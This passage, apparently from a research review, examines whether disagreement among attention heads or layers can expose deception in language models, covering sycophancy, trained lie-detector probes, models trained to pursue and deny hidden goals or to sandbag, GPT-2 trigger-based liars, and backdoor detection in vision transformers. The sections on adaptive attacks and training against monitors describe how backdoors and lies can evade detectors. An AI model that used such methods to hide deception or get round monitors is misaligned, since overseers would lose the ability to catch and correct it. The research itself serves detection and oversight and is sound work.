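Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, gives a stronger hint of conflict between components. Pandey ranked the heads of twelve models twice, once by how strongly they responded to a user's wrong opinion and once by how strongly they responded to false statements. Between 40 and 87 percent of the top heads were the same in both rankings.

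Switching off these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28 to 81 percent, but the model's accuracy at judging facts stayed at about 70 percent. The shared heads therefore normally reduce sycophantic agreement, while something else in the network increases it.

More conflict among the heads would not necessarily indicate a false answer. With the shared heads working, Gemma resisted the user's error 72 percent of the time. If these heads counter the error most strongly in those cases, disagreement would be highest when the model is honest. Pandey did not measure how much the heads disagreed in either case.

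The opposing components may also be at different depths. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies one group of heads in the first half of a 32-layer network that carries the user's opinion, and another in the second half that retrieves the answer. A score that compares only heads in the same layer would miss a conflict between these groups.

### What trained lie detectors measure

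Most deception detectors are probes that learn from labelled examples. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones. Accuracy was no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70 to 80 percent on models above 7 billion, and over 90 percent on versions of those models trained to reason. They also repeatedly found and removed one direction that carried information about deception, and counted between 20 and nearly 100 such directions.

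A single score for deception may not work for every kind of lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the best universal probe raised the AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline. Choosing the best probe for each kind of deception raised it by 0.108, although the researchers made that choice after seeing the results.

For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained more powerful probes on about 163,000 conversations, labelled by whether the model's final reply contradicts information it should have from the conversation. One test, SHADE-Arena, gives an AI agent an ordinary task and sometimes a secret second task the user didn't request. After each action, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The best probe detected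 actions that served the secret task with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions.

Another test rules out the possibility that a probe detected lies from the text alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues used models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two of these models denied having a particular goal, but only one was lying. Without the models' reasoning, the transcripts had the same structure. A probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At its threshold, it flagged 94 percent of the lies and 3 percent of the honest denials.

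The models' output probabilities contained much of the same information. After each denial, the researchers asked whether the model had answered truthfully and compared the probability of an admission with that of another denial. Across eight models with hidden goals, this simple score had a median AUROC of 0.913, versus 0.908 for the probe.

The probe's success also depended on whether the model seemed to hold the relevant belief. One model had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94 percent of these denials with 2 percent false alarms. When the prompt said that the customer had a free account, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2 percent of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model believes it has no such goal when it serves free customers.

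A similar problem arose with a model trained to underperform at mathematics and deny it. The probe's AUROC was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. A monitor that looks for a conflict with known information would have the same limit, because no conflict can arise unless the model has that information available.

A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a usable false-alarm rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs, and at 1 percent it caught only 18.9 percent. The false-alarm rate applies to each turn, so at the 2 percent setting a harmless 20-turn run would have about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm, if the turns were independent.

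In *AgentDecept*, Gemini produced the agents' actions, but the probe read the internal values of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe can't have detected conflict inside the deceptive model, so a deception probe can succeed by picking up signs that any capable reader could find in the text.

None of these detectors measures disagreement. Some of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes read six layers together, so they could use differences between layers. But on most of the larger models, their AUROC on SHADE-Arena was within 0.05 of the AUROC of simpler probes, which score each layer separately and average the results. On Kimi K3, however, the probes that read the layers together reached 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the simplest probe.

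### A liar compared with a model that is merely wrong

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) comes closest to testing the conflict hypothesis in language models. Nyoma trained GPT-2 to answer simple questions correctly, but to give a false answer when the prompt contained a trigger word. A separate copy, the "naive liar", learned only the false answers. If lying causes conflict, the conflict should appear in the triggered model but not in the naive liar, even though both give the same wrong answers.

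One of Nyoma's measures is a form of layer disagreement. It uses the logit lens to count how many different words rank first across the upper layers. In GPT-2 small, this count distinguished lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.92, and from the naive liar's answers with an AUROC of 0.97.

The main measure, residual rank, looks at how varied the token vectors are within a layer:

R = 1 − (σ_1 + … + σ_8) / Σ_i σ_i

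The singular values σ_i, in descending order, describe how strongly the vectors extend along each of their main directions. If the eight largest account for 90 percent of the total, R is 0.1. In GPT-2 small, R averaged 0.076 for honest answers, 0.165 for lies and 0.077 for the naive liar.

The trigger may explain part of this difference, since only the lying prompts contained it. It also made those prompts longer, and R tends to rise with length. Nyoma checked the effect of length in a larger model by padding the honest prompts with the repeated word "Note:". The lies still had a higher R (0.238 versus 0.179), but the check is incomplete because repeating one word adds less variety than an instruction to lie.

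The naive liar is also an imperfect example of sincere error. It started from GPT-2's ordinary training, so it may still have contained some of the right answers. If it did, its low R would support the objection that a practised liar shows no conflict.

Nyoma asked three newer models for false answers as part of a story. R was higher for the false answer than for the honest one on all 92 facts. This is what the objection about fiction predicts, since a model that stays in character as requested isn't deceiving anyone. R also rose when two of the models invented false answers to win a bluffing game, but the prompt still told them to mislead the other player.

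Uncertainty can also raise R. In the smallest of the three models, R averaged 0.208 for ordinary hallucinations and 0.176 for honest answers. Comparing a lie with an honest answer to the same question helps control for this, but a monitor has only one answer, so it can't make that comparison.

Nyoma's results also give little support to the idea that the true answer appears alongside the false one in a model's intermediate layers. In GPT-2, the logit lens recovered the true answer from those layers in only 5 to 15 percent of cases. The layers often ranked different words first when the model lied, but those words were rarely the true answer.

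### Hidden triggers in image models

DetectViT, the detector for image models by Huang and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence that comparing attention heads can expose hidden behaviour. An attacker trains a backdoored model to behave normally unless an image contains a trigger, and then to give the result the attacker wants. DetectViT uses the two scores described earlier to look for triggered images. A conspicuous trigger raises the cosine similarity between heads' attention, and a faint one raises the variance of their attention entropy.

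Huang and colleagues set the threshold for each score at three standard deviations above its average on 128 clean images from a separate collection of wildlife photographs. DetectViT flags an image if either score exceeds its threshold.

DetectViT was tested on four attacks. BadViT and TrojViT target image classifiers, BadCLIP targets a model that matches images with captions, and BadVision targets the part of LLaVA that processes images. The table shows the percentage of images that DetectViT flagged. The last two columns show how many triggered images each score detected on its own.

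| Attack | Trigger | Triggered images | Clean images | Similarity alone | Entropy variance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | Visible patch | 100 | 1.58 | 100 | 80.4 |
| TrojViT | Visible patches | 90.8 | 5.94 | 90.4 | 44.2 |
| BadCLIP | Visible patch | 100 | 0.17 | 100 | 89.5 |
| BadVision | Faint pattern | 96.0 | 3.00 | 0 | 96.0 |

The similarity score missed every BadVision trigger, while entropy variance caught 96 percent of them. The visible patches made the heads more alike, so a monitor that flagged only low similarity would have missed them.

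The low false-alarm rate on BadCLIP depended on the images used to set the thresholds. With 128 photographs of food instead of wildlife, DetectViT still caught every trigger, but false alarms rose from 0.17 to 8.52 percent. If 500 of 10,000 images contained triggers, that would mean about 809 false alarms instead of 16. Even with the wildlife photographs, DetectViT's false-alarm rates on the other three attacks were far above the 0.15 percent or less that Huang and colleagues expected for each score.

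A planted trigger differs from strategic deception in several ways. The trigger is a specific feature of the input, and the attacker has trained the model to respond to it, so it is likely to affect attention strongly. A model that lies to reach a goal may be responding to the meaning of a whole conversation, with no particular token for its heads to converge on. The backdoored model also doesn't need to know the right answer and withhold it. DetectViT therefore shows that comparing heads can reveal unusual processing of an input, but not that it can reveal a conflict between a model's knowledge and its output.

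### Would the signal survive training?

A developer might penalise head disagreement during training to try to make a model more honest. The model could reduce the penalty by telling the truth, but it could also keep lying with heads that disagree less, because making heads agree doesn't necessarily change the answer. If a lie earns a reward, training may favour lying with less disagreement.

Huang and colleagues tested something similar by giving the attacker access to DetectViT's scores. The attacker trained the backdoor as before, but added a penalty for high scores. For BadViT and BadCLIP, penalising only the similarity between heads made their entropy more uneven, so DetectViT still caught every trigger.

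Penalising both scores had mixed results. DetectViT still caught every BadViT trigger, and the model's accuracy on clean images fell from 83 to 41 percent. It caught only 0.3 percent of BadCLIP triggers, but that attack's success rate fell from nearly 100 to 15 percent. The results for TrojViT didn't change, because that attack alters only the final classifier, not the attention heads.

The BadVision results don't fully support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can't suppress the signals without destroying the attack. When the attack was trained against entropy variance alone, it still worked 35 percent of the time, and DetectViT caught none of the triggers. An attacker who could try three images would succeed at least once about 73 percent of the time, if the attempts were independent.

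Training that targets only behaviour may leave the internal signal intact. When Meta updated the post-training of Llama-3.1-70B to produce Llama-3.3-70B, sycophancy fell tenfold, but Pandey found that most of the top heads for sycophancy and for false statements still overlapped. Pandey also trained two smaller models against sycophancy, which reduced it by 46 and 93 percent, but the AUROC of a probe for the internal signal changed by less than 0.05.

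In Nyoma's bluffing game, residual rank still separated lies from honest answers when the model was told to sound natural and avoid suspicion. This is a weaker test than training the model to hide its lies, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Nyoma leaves open whether training against the measure would stop it from working.

A developer can also weaken the signal indirectly by repeatedly discarding versions of a model that set off the monitor. The surviving version may be honest, or its deception may be harder to detect. Keeping the monitor out of both training and the choice between versions would reduce this risk.

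### An experiment to separate deception from uncertainty

A better test would compare a lie with a sincere error when the prompt and the answer are identical. Researchers could make two copies of one model, A and B, and choose two sets of questions. They would train A to lie about set 1 when it has an incentive, and to believe false answers to set 2. They would train B the other way round. On every question, one copy would then be lying and the other would be mistaken.

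The researchers would first have to check these beliefs by questioning both copies without the incentive. The lying copy should then give the right answer, while the mistaken copy should still give the false one. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a similar check in another test, keeping a question only if the model gave the same answer in all ten neutral runs.

If D_A1 is copy A's average disagreement on set 1, and the other terms follow the same pattern, the effect of lying is

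½ [(D_A1 − D_B1) + (D_B2 − D_A2)]

This cancels any constant difference between the copies or between the sets. Suppose sincere errors on set 1 give a disagreement of 0.30 in A and 0.20 in B, set 2 adds 0.02 to both, and lying adds 0.05. Disagreement is then 0.35 for A and 0.20 for B on set 1, and 0.32 for A and 0.27 for B on set 2. The formula gives ½ (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.05, the effect of lying. Comparing the copies on set 1 alone would have given 0.15.

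Because the true and false answers are known, the researchers could also measure how much each head favours one over the other and take the standard deviation across heads. They should decide in advance to count a higher value as a sign of deception. With 200 lies and 200 sincere errors, an AUROC near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.03.

A test for uncertainty would add questions whose answers neither copy of the model has learned, and compare its guesses with lies that have the same output probability. If disagreement reflects deception, it should be higher for the lies than for both the guesses and the sincere errors. If it reflects uncertainty, it should be no higher for the lies than for the guesses. Further prompts would have the model give the same false answers in an openly fictional story. If disagreement were as high for these answers as for the lies, the measure would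 be detecting any departure from a known fact, not only deception.

The comparison should include output probability, an ordinary probe and the model's own answer when asked if it was truthful, since disagreement is useful only if it reveals lies that these miss. The researchers should also repeat the test at several stages of training, because the copies will become practised at lying. If disagreement is high at first but fades as they learn, a monitor might detect a lie that a model has just made up but miss one that it has told many times.
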